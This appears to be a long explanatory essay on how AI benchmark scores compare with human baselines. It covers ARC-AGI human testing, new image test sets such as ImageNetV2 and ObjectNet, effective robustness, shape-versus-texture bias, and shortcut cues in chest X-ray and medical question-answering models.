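*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the organisers' human score for the first version of ARC-AGI came from two people, who got 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* (2024) tested many more people on the public tasks. On average they solved 47.8% of the harder set with one attempt per task and 64.2% with three, although 98.8% of all the public tasks were solved by at least one person. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on a hidden set, far above the averages in *H-ARC* but well below the two original testers.

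*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) estimates that that score cost $20,000 per task, compared with $200 per task for a run that scored 76%. "Superhuman" can therefore also mean either better than people regardless of cost, or better than people for the same money or time.

For the second version, the organisers tested 407 members of the public in 90-minute sessions. They kept a task only if at least two people had solved it, or part of it, within two attempts. They can therefore accurately say that the group as a whole solved 100% of the tasks, but individuals typically scored much lower. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when averaged by task.

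The disagreement is over which of these numbers a model has to beat. The 100% figure establishes that the tasks are solvable, which was its purpose, but it is a poor guide to what one person would score. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmarks, says that nine or ten people tried each task on average. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle and ten people try it, there is a 26% chance that two or more succeed, which is enough to keep the puzzle in the benchmark. The average may understate what people can do when they persist, because participants received a fee for attending and $5 for each task they solved, so anyone who wanted to earn as much as possible had a reason to skip hard puzzles.

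In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on this version. That score is at least 20 points above the average participant's and 4 points below what the group achieved together.

The third version consists of small games without instructions, and it scores players by how few actions they need. At first, the baseline on each level was the second-best human player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which describes tests on 458 people, explains that one player's lucky early choice could distort such a strict standard, so the organisers switched to the median player. Together with another scoring change, this raised scores by only about half a point, but it changed what a score of 100% means. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence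 that the model is more efficient than a typical player, but it doesn't show how the model compares with the best players.

The same model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. A fair comparison therefore has to specify the test conditions for both the model and the people.

### When a rough baseline is enough

Flaws in the human baseline often don't matter when a machine is far ahead, provided its lead is larger than anything better testing could add to the human score. For example, we can conclude that a car is faster than a person without knowing to the nearest second how fast people run.

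By the end of 2015, the best model's error rate on ImageNet was 3.57%, which was 1.5 points lower than that of the first person tested. This lead is larger than the sampling margin of 1.1 points, so chance in the choice of photographs no longer explains it well. But it is smaller than the 3.4 points the person might have gained from knowing the categories better, so someone who had studied the list properly could quite possibly still have matched or beaten the models.

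GPT-6.2's lead over the average participant on ARC-AGI-2 is less likely to result from the test rules. In *H-ARC*, two extra attempts per task raised people's average by 16 points, which gives some idea of how much the rules can matter, and the model's lead is larger than that. Its lead over the best people is much smaller. On the first version of ARC-AGI, GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% and the better of the two original testers scored 98%, a difference of half a task on a set of 100.

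A large lead also doesn't show that a system is better than people if the official answers are unreliable. Suppose they are wrong on 10% of questions. Someone who answers every question correctly then scores 90%, while a system that has learned to reproduce the answer-writers' mistakes could score 97%. The system would lead by 7 points even though the person is better at the task.

Benchmarks can also understate a system's ability. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines a system that detects a cancer on a scan where no human expert can see one. If the official answers come from experts, the system's correct answer is marked wrong, and its score falls as it detects more cancers that they miss. Following up the patients would show who was correct. Chess avoids the problem because the rules determine who wins, whatever grandmasters think of the moves. Accident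 counts likewise provide a measure of driving that doesn't depend on expert opinion.

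## New test images collected for old benchmarks

Even a carefully measured human baseline applies to only one set of images. To test whether a model's lead holds on new examples of the same task, researchers can collect new photographs and score the unchanged model on them. Some have repeated a benchmark's original procedure as closely as they could. Others have changed the procedure to remove a known bias, such as people's habit of photographing chairs upright and from the front.

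### Repeating the ImageNet recipe

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps that had produced ImageNet's test photographs. They searched Flickr for pictures from the same period and showed them in grids of 48 to paid online workers, who selected the pictures that contained a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture. The grids also included some original test photographs, so the researchers could measure how often workers selected those. For each of the 1,000 classes, they then drew ten new photographs with similar selection rates, and they removed mistakes by hand.

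With one guess per photograph, every model was less accurate on the new images, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With five guesses, the best model fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. Chance can't explain these drops, because the margin of error with 10,000 photographs is about one point.

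The ranking of the models barely changed. The best model on the old photographs came third on the new ones, the fourth-best came first, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They found that accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points and the ranking again changed little.

### Overfitting or harder pictures

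Overfitting to the old test photographs was the obvious suspect. If it had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since they had the most tuning behind them. In fact they tended to lose slightly less. On ImageNet, a straight line describes the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Two models that score 70% and 80% on the old photographs should therefore score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones. The better model's lead grows from 10 points to 11.1, whereas overfitting would have shrunk it. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting would not shrink the lead if it lowered every model's score by about the same amount.

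"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" found better support for another explanation, that the new photographs were slightly harder. Its three test sets came from the same pool of Flickr pictures and differed only in how often workers had selected the pictures.

| Pictures in the test set | Average share of workers selecting them | Change in accuracy, one guess | Change in accuracy, five guesses |
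|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Any with a rate of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| The ten with the highest rates in each class | 93% | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

Although the researchers had checked the labels in all three sets, accuracy differed by 14 points between the hardest and the easiest. This is about as large as the accuracy range across all the post-AlexNet neural networks they tested. With five guesses per image, the difference was 10 points, while the first model called "superhuman" on ImageNet beat the human score by 0.16 points. A lead that small can easily depend on how the test images were selected.

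The matched set was much harder even though workers had selected the original photographs at almost the same rate, 71%. This may be because ten votes give only a rough measure of a picture's clarity. A picture that half of all workers would select has a 17% chance of getting at least seven votes out of ten. Flickr searches return many poor matches, so a fair number of pictures that got their votes by chance may have entered the new set. The original photographs had already passed an earlier selection, so fewer of them would have got their votes by chance.

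The scoring rule also accounts for part of the drop. If a photograph shows a keyboard on a desk and the official label is "desk", a model that answers "keyboard" gets no credit. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to such photographs, which it found to be more common in the new set. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found two valid labels for 23.85% of the new photographs and more than two for another 24.03%. But the next experiment showed that a drop remains when any valid label counts as correct.

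### People on both sets of photographs

If the new photographs were harder for everyone, people's accuracy should have fallen as well. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this with five people, who trained far more thoroughly than the people who set the original ImageNet baseline. They practised on old test photographs outside the final test, had 100 example pictures of each class to consult, and wrote a guide to classes that are easily confused. Each then labelled 1,000 photographs from the old set and 1,000 from the new one, shuffled together. Half of the photographs took them less than about 26 seconds each, but some took as long as 40 minutes. Any valid label counted as correct.

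| | Old photographs | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, a standard model | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes, the best model | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

Each person's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, while the models lost between 5 and 9 points. Images with more than one valid label therefore explain perhaps half of the original drop. The rest comes from something that makes the new photographs harder for models but hardly any harder for people.

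The best model scored clearly higher than person A and slightly higher than person B on the old photographs, but lower than all five people on the new ones. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the model's deficit against A could be due to chance, but its deficit against B is too large for that.

All five people tested had helped write the paper, so they were highly motivated and not typical. Three of them had also helped label the photographs, then taken a six-month break before training for the test. The other two had never seen the photographs and still beat the best model on both sets. After the test, all five reviewed the valid labels again without seeing their own answers. This may have raised the human scores, but it should have raised them on both sets, so it is a poor explanation for why only the models' scores fell.

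People's remaining mistakes were mostly on photographs of animals. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, person C scored 99.1% on the old photographs and 99.8% on the new ones, while the best model scored 95.0% and 89.1%. All five people mislabeled the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models in the study mislabeled the same 27 photographs, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup and a nail.

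### Household objects in unusual positions

The photographs in ImageNetV2 still reflected the habits of people who post on Flickr. To remove the influence of these habits, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. A web page on the worker's phone named an object and a room, and drew a box over the camera image. The worker turned the object until it lined up with the box and took the picture. The researchers had chosen the room, the rotation and the camera angle at random, so a teapot might lie on its side on a bathroom floor. *ObjectNet* contains 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet.

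Six leading models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 kinds of object. One of them, ResNet-152, was right only 29% of the time. In a preliminary test, seven people scored about 95%. The photographs are in some ways easier than ImageNet's, because the objects are mostly centred and unobstructed.

Each photograph came with a record of its room, rotation and camera angle, so the researchers could check whether these caused the drop. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 points between rotations, and 15 points between camera angles. When they kept only the conditions in which the models did well, most of the lost accuracy returned. Training ResNet-152 on eight of the new photographs of each object raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, whereas the same amount of training typically adds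 about 37 points on other image datasets.

*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, argues that many of the photographs show cluttered scenes, and that the testers should have cropped them to the object before asking a model to name it. A model that answers "table" when shown a teapot on a table has correctly named something in the photograph. This problem probably explains some of the drop, but a substantial part remained after the reanalysis accounted for such problems.

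Newer models have recovered most of the lost accuracy. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a Meta model trained on 5.4 billion captioned pictures and then 22 million videos. It names an object by comparing the picture with each class name, without having trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. It scored 88.2% on the ObjectNet classes that also appear in ImageNet, and 85.4% on the whole of ImageNet. The two figures cover different classes, so they don't give an exact gap, but any drop is far smaller than the earlier 40 points. The model is still about seven points below the preliminary human score. These results date from April 2025, and later models may well have closed that gap.

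### Effective robustness

A higher score on new photographs can mean two things. The model may have become better at recognising things in general, or it may have become better at coping with the change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate these with a measure called effective robustness. They plot ordinary models' accuracy on the new set against their accuracy on the old one and fit a line. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the new set minus the accuracy that the line gives for its old score:

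ρ = new accuracy − β(old accuracy)

Here β is the fitted line. Taori and colleagues use two imaginary models to show why this measure is needed. One scores 80% on the old set and 75% on the new one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores 1 point higher on the new set, but it also scored 10 points higher on the old one. With the ImageNetV2 line from above as β, we would expect the first model to score 1.11 × 80 − 20.2, or 68.6%, on the new set. It scored 75%, so its effective robustness is +6.4 points. We would expect the second to score 79.7%, so its effective robustness is −3.7 points.

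A model can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate than comparable models. On a test with video frames, models trained to resist deliberate tampering averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But they were 8.5 points less accurate on the difficult frames than comparable models without that training, because they had lost so much accuracy overall. Taori and colleagues therefore also compare each model directly with the version it came from.

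A study of 204 models found that most techniques meant to make models robust did not make them more robust to naturally occurring changes. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but even that was unreliable. Among the accurate models, the largest gains over the accuracy predicted from their original test scores were between one and two points, and one model trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than predicted.

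Perception Encoder, a more recent model, loses less accuracy on the new photographs than the line predicts. It scored 85.4% on the original images and 80.2% on ImageNetV2, a drop of about 5 points. The line predicts 74.6%, a drop of about 11 points, so the model's effective robustness is about 5.6 points. This figure is rough, because the line comes from models that scored no higher than 83%, and because Taori and colleagues fit theirs on a stretched scale that works better near 100%.

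### Accuracy on the line

The regularity behind effective robustness is good evidence that benchmark gains transfer. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found it well beyond ImageNet. Accuracy on familiar data strongly predicted accuracy on changed data in satellite images, wildlife camera photographs, and a task where models judge an object's orientation. The relationship held across models with different designs, amounts of training data and training times, and was much tighter than the theory of distribution shift gives reason to expect.

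Recht and colleagues offer a simple way in which such a line could arise. Suppose that each model has a single level of skill, s, and each picture a single level of difficulty. The difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a model's chance of getting a picture right depends only on its skill minus the picture's difficulty, and follows the standard bell curve's cumulative distribution Φ, then its accuracy on the whole test is

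Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

With σ = 1, raising the mean difficulty from 0 to 0.5 lowers the accuracy of a model with skill 1 from 76% to 64%, and that of a model with skill 2 from 92% to 86%. The order stays the same, and if we plot Φ⁻¹ of each accuracy instead of the accuracy itself, all models lie exactly on a straight line. The better model also loses less accuracy, even though the example includes no overfitting. This slightly weakens the earlier argument, because better models could still have smaller drops if there were some overfitting.

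Recht and colleagues present this only as a plausible model. It also conflicts with Shankar and colleagues' finding that people lost almost no accuracy, because it implies that a person as skilled as a neural network should lose as much as the network does. The difficulty that shifts the networks along their line must be specific to networks, so the line can't predict how they will compare with people.

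Recent systems show the same pattern. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested general-purpose models on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as counting points and completing jigsaws, using an in-distribution set and an out-of-distribution set. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the first set and 80.6% on the second, Gemini 4 Argon 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3% and 48.7%. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, and higher-scoring models lost fewer points. *AdaLoop* tested these models zero-shot, without training them on either set, so the second set may simply have been harder.

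*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks give the same answer usually follows a line with nearly the same slope and position. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so a hospital with unlabelled scans from a new machine could run several networks on its old and new scans, fit a line to their agreement rates, and use it to estimate each network's accuracy on the new scans. The paper does not claim that this always works, but the hospital can check whether the agreement rates fall on a line.

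### Where the line breaks

The relationship was weaker in some cases that Miller and colleagues examined, including tumour detection in tissue slides from different hospitals and some kinds of artificial image distortion. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add snow and other changes to pictures at five levels of strength. It tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking could vary with the type and strength of the change, so the best model in light snow may not be the best when snow covers half the object. Because the pictures were artificial, some of the differences between models may reflect quirks of the generator, though the researchers did filter out pictures that no longer showed the right object.

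The relationship can even reverse. Suppose that 90% of the boats in a dataset are on water and 90% of the cars are on roads, and that both shares fall to 10% in a new dataset. A model that uses only the background scores 90% on the old data and 10% on the new, while a model that uses only shape, and is right 80% of the time, scores 80% on both. Anyone who picked the model with the higher old score would get the one that does worse on the new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows, mathematically and in experiments, that models with higher accuracy on familiar data can also have lower accuracy on changed data when errors in the training labels are combined with features unrelated to the right answer.

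Such reversals seem to be uncommon in collections of natural photographs. But most of the datasets that support the line contain new pictures of the same things, and a shortcut that works on the old pictures will often work on the new ones too. A strong correlation across such datasets therefore can't rule out that all the models share a shortcut.

### When the training data comes from the whole web

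ObjectNet was a hard test in 2019 because the models had learned from about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, few of which showed household objects in unusual positions, such as a teapot on its side. Perception Encoder learned from about 5.4 billion pictures. If only one in 100,000 of them showed a household object in an unusual position, that would still be 54,000 pictures, more than ObjectNet contains.

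Training sets of this size are now common. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on ImageNet rose steadily as the number of different training pictures increased from 1 billion to 5 billion. Video may help especially with unusual positions, since a moving camera records an object from many sides. Adding video raised *Perception Encoder*'s score by 1.1 points on ObjectNet and only 0.2 on ImageNet, though other differences between the test sets could also explain the larger gain.

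Barbu and colleagues anticipated that their test photographs might end up in training data. Photographs in a well-known bird dataset had already turned out to overlap with ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues therefore put a red border one pixel wide around every ObjectNet picture, so that others could search for copies in a training set, and they forbade anyone to train on the pictures. These measures help against copies, but they don't stop models from training on other people's photographs of objects in unusual positions, such as teapots on their sides.

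Training on such photographs is legitimate and makes a model better. Someone who wants a model to find objects in untidy kitchens can rely on a score of 88%. But in 2019 a high score would have been evidence that a model could handle a kind of picture that was rare in its training data. Today a model may get the same score because it has trained on many such pictures, and outsiders can't tell without access to the training data. Recht and colleagues suggested that benchmark makers keep an extra test set hidden for several years. This would reveal overfitting to the public test set, but by the time anyone used the hidden photographs, the web would contain many more like them.

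## Tests for shortcuts in image classifiers and medical scans

A shortcut can still work on new photographs, so researchers who want to know which cue a model uses have to separate cues that normally occur together. They can make two cues point to different answers, remove the cue the task is supposed to require, or test the model somewhere the shortcut no longer works.

### Shape against texture

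A model that correctly labels a photograph of a cat may be using the cat's outline or its fur. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and models on images in which the two cues conflict. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were then the standard kind of image classifier.) Software that repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another produced 1,280 such images, including a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 kinds of object, and were told that there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks trained on ImageNet labelled the same images.

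| | Shape answers, as a share of answers that matched either the shape or the texture |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

GoogLeNet, which had beaten one of the two people tested on ImageNet, seems to have done so largely without the cue that people prefer.

Classifiers can use shortcuts on ImageNet because a small patch of a photograph is often enough to identify the object. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of anything large. Given five guesses per photograph, it got 70.0% of ImageNet right, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the object. When trained and tested on these pictures, the patch network got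 10.0% right and ResNet-50 got 79.0%.

After training on the repainted pictures, ResNet-50 gave shape answers 81% of the time instead of 22%, so its reliance on texture came mostly from the training pictures, not from an inability to use shape. Another version was trained on both repainted and ordinary pictures, then on ordinary ones alone. Its ImageNet accuracy was only 0.6 percentage points higher than the standard model's, but it scored 75.1 for locating objects on a different dataset, compared with the standard model's 70.7.

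Newer models give more shape answers. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. When the models chose from a list, 52.9% to 73.8% of their answers were based on shape. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports 92% to 99% for three image generators used as classifiers, the same range as for individual people.

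### Problems with the shape score

A human-like score on this test is weaker evidence of human-like sight than it appears. Kim, Lee and colleagues point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that the score is a ratio. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%, although the first model recognises very little.

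Many of the images are also unclear. When Kim and colleagues allowed ImageNet networks to output any of their labels, the output matched the shape in only 4% of images on average and the texture in 21%. People often disagreed about what the textures were. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes. Some of the people in the original experiment may therefore have chosen the shape because they couldn't identify the texture.

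Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the texture filled the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture. They also note that people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. In their own tests, they removed cues instead of setting them against each other. They suppressed texture by smoothing away fine detail while keeping the edges, and suppressed shape by cutting each picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them.

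A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture, so it can't have needed texture as much as the earlier experiment suggested. It kept 83% when the picture was cut into nine pieces and shuffled, but only 28% with 36 pieces, which destroys small shapes such as a wheel or an ear. People kept 76% with 36 pieces, and the same network kept 62% after training with a modern method. The two experiments gave different answers about which cue the older networks relied on, but both found a large difference between those networks and people. Shuffling also creates false edges, so some of the loss may come from how unnatural the pictures look.

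Putting two cues in conflict shows which one a model follows, while removing a cue shows whether the model can still classify images without it. A model might follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still recognise a cat from its outline.

Current models differ in which visual cues they follow. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) created seven new types of conflict between cues and collected ten human answers for every image. One type showed an object with the word for a different object written across it. People named the pictured object 67.5% of the time and the word 32.5%. Two open models, Google's Gemma-4-12B and InternVL3.5-8B, named the pictured object 93.4% and 56.7% of the time, respectively. Other images combined the coarse forms of one picture with the fine detail of another. People went by the coarse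 forms 79.5% of the time, while four of the models did so 42% to 60% of the time.

### Pneumonia and the hospital it came from

In medicine, a shortcut can make a model look better than doctors. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 112,120 public chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They reported that it detected pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists".

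The comparison used 420 X-rays and four radiologists. It scored readers by F1, which combines the share of a reader's pneumonia diagnoses that are correct with the share of pneumonia cases the reader finds. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, but the best radiologist scored 0.442. The researchers had no independent record of who had pneumonia, so they scored each reader, including CheXNet, against the answers of the other four. The radiologists also did not have the patient's history or a side view. The result therefore supports only the claim that CheXNet agreed with the other readers more than the average radiologist did, on X-rays from the same collection as its training images.

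A year later, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reproduced the CheXNet design and tested it across three hospital systems. The paper measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on X-rays from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

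The shortcut was probably the hospital where each X-ray was taken. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and rates every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one. We can test it on pairs made up of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from the NIH, so the rule ranks 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital. These ties count as half, so the total is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set.

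A network could easily follow this rule. When the researchers trained one to name the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from either place. They also trained pneumonia models on samples in which they controlled how common the disease was at each hospital. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the models did better on new X-rays from those two hospitals than models trained on balanced samples, but the advantage didn't carry over to X-rays from Indiana. This is the best evidence that the models used the hospital as a cue, because the samples differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from.

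Accuracy dropped clearly in only three of the five comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. Models trained at a single hospital did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from their own hospital. But only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so those results are imprecise, and the NIH model's AUC there could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.64 to 0.81.

Such cues can come from the X-ray view and from medical devices as well as from the hospital. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a model trained to ignore whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. It did better than a standard model at outside hospitals, which suggests that beam direction had been a misleading cue. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal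 models* (2026) found that a newer model judged chest X-rays abnormal partly because they showed pacemaker wires or heart-monitor leads, which indicate that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

A drop in accuracy alone doesn't identify a shortcut. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 detector whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of X-rays from the same institution. The second set covered a longer part of the pandemic, so the cases may have been different or harder. Zech and colleagues had stronger evidence of a shortcut because they also varied the suspected cue.

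### Scores without the image

Researchers can test models that answer written questions about pictures by withholding the pictures. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness* with diagnostic questions from two medical journals. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On questions from *JAMA*, it scored 86.6% with the images and 82.9% without them.

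Many of these questions describe the patient, so a good doctor could answer some of them without the image too. Gu and colleagues therefore picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without it, where guessing would give 20%. The wrong options seem to have helped. When the researchers replaced all four with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, while its score with the image rose from 66.3% to 90.9%.

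*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were removed. The models often described the missing images in detail. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories, so a test that asks for guesses may underestimate how much of a benchmark can be answered from the text alone.

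Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model, which could not process images, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On a hidden test set from the same benchmark, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, a superhuman score by the usual definition.

The share of accuracy that a model keeps can exaggerate the problem, because it includes lucky guesses. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) subtracts the chance score, c, from both results:

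share kept = (score without image − c) / (score with image − c)

On two benchmarks, a small model had seemed to keep similar shares of its accuracy, 0.83 and 0.85. After the correction, the shares were 0.27 and 0.66. The same formula gives these results for the models above, including two that Asadi and colleagues tested on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each:

| Test and model | With image | Without image | Chance | Share kept above chance |
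|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 journal questions, GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 20% | 38% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 20% | 31% |

*Mirage* states that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Its own counts for Gemini 3 Pro don't fit this, since the model scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

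The image matters far more on some tests. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) consists of 522 visual tasks, such as judging whether a musician could reach the conductor. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them. On *MedRealMM* (2026), which uses real online consultations, leading models scored between 23% and 35% without images and 14 to 20 points higher with them. So current models can use images, and a benchmark can be designed to require them.

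### Why training permits it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the habit to the way these models learn. Training penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the correct answer. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image, and let H measure the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The best model that ignores the image then does worse than the best model that uses it by only

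H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Suppose the answer to a type of question is "yes" 95% of the time, and the image always settles it. Ignoring the image then adds 0.29 bits to the loss per question, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. The more predictable the answers are, the less a model can reduce its loss by using the image. Training sets also contain no questions with missing images, so training doesn't teach the model to point out when one is missing.

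Ahmed and colleagues added such examples, with blank or wrong images, and trained models to decline to answer them. The rate at which models answered as if they had the right image fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But the models also refused some valid images. Four versions of one model that differed only in their random seed refused between 3.5% and 25% of valid images, which is another case of underspecification.

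### Swapping the image

Withholding an image is a crude test, because the result depends on whether a model will answer without it. Without images, GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 journal questions, far below chance, because it often refused to answer. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model reads images.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, replaced each X-ray with another patient's. When asked whether the lungs show fluid, for example, a model should keep its answer if the two patients match on that finding and change it if they differ. Four systems partly passed, keeping 74% to 82% of their correct answers when the patients matched and changing 48% to 60% of them when the patients differed. Another model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question, whichever X-ray it received.

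These differences were not visible in overall accuracy. A language model that received only the questions scored 55.3%, which was higher than two of the models that received the X-rays. It scored 91.8% on a part of the test where every patient had the condition in question, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50% to 73%. All the systems were openly available models, so the strongest commercial ones might have done better.

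Gu and colleagues made a similar swap on 40 journal questions, choosing a new image that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret this as reliance on memorised links between images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would have kept giving the old answer and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must have followed the new image about half the time. They also acknowledge that some of its errors may be due to the new images being harder.

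### When a shortcut is a fault

People use shortcuts too. In the 2026 conflict test, they named the written word instead of the pictured object for almost a third of the images. Radiologists also rely on context. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite research in which radiologists did worse without the patient's history. A doctor who reads "fever and productive cough" has good reason to expect pneumonia before looking at the X-ray.

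A cue that differs from the ones people use can still be a good one. Burgert and colleagues found that models for satellite images rely more on texture than models for ordinary photographs do. This makes sense because a forest has no characteristic outline. Gavrikov and colleagues call such preferences "neither good nor bad per se", since reading the text in a picture is a mistake in some tasks and the goal of others.

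Whether a cue is a fault depends on whether it stays reliable in use and whether it tells the user anything new. If pneumonia stayed as common at Mount Sinai and as rare at the NIH as in the training data, the hospital would remain a reliable cue, and an AUC of 0.931 would correctly describe how well the model ranks X-rays pooled from both. But a doctor at Mount Sinai already knows which hospital the patient is in. The model's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone.

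## People and models tested on the same images

A comparison between people and models can be unfair even when both are given the same images. In the test that set shape against texture, people saw each picture only briefly, while the networks processed the whole picture with no time limit. Such conditions can favour either side, and changing them has sometimes changed the result.

### Performance and competence

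In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is how it behaves when tested. Babies stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats than at one in which it rests on a surface, so they expect unsupported objects to fall. They still drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, probably because they can't yet control their hands very well.

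A fixed list of answers can handicap a machine in a similar way. Some patterns of visual noise look meaningless to people, but networks trained on ImageNet confidently label them as objects such as a crossword puzzle. A person might describe the same pattern as black, white and grey bars on a swirling background, but the network has to pick one of its labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from those labels too, people picked the networks' answers more often than chance would predict.

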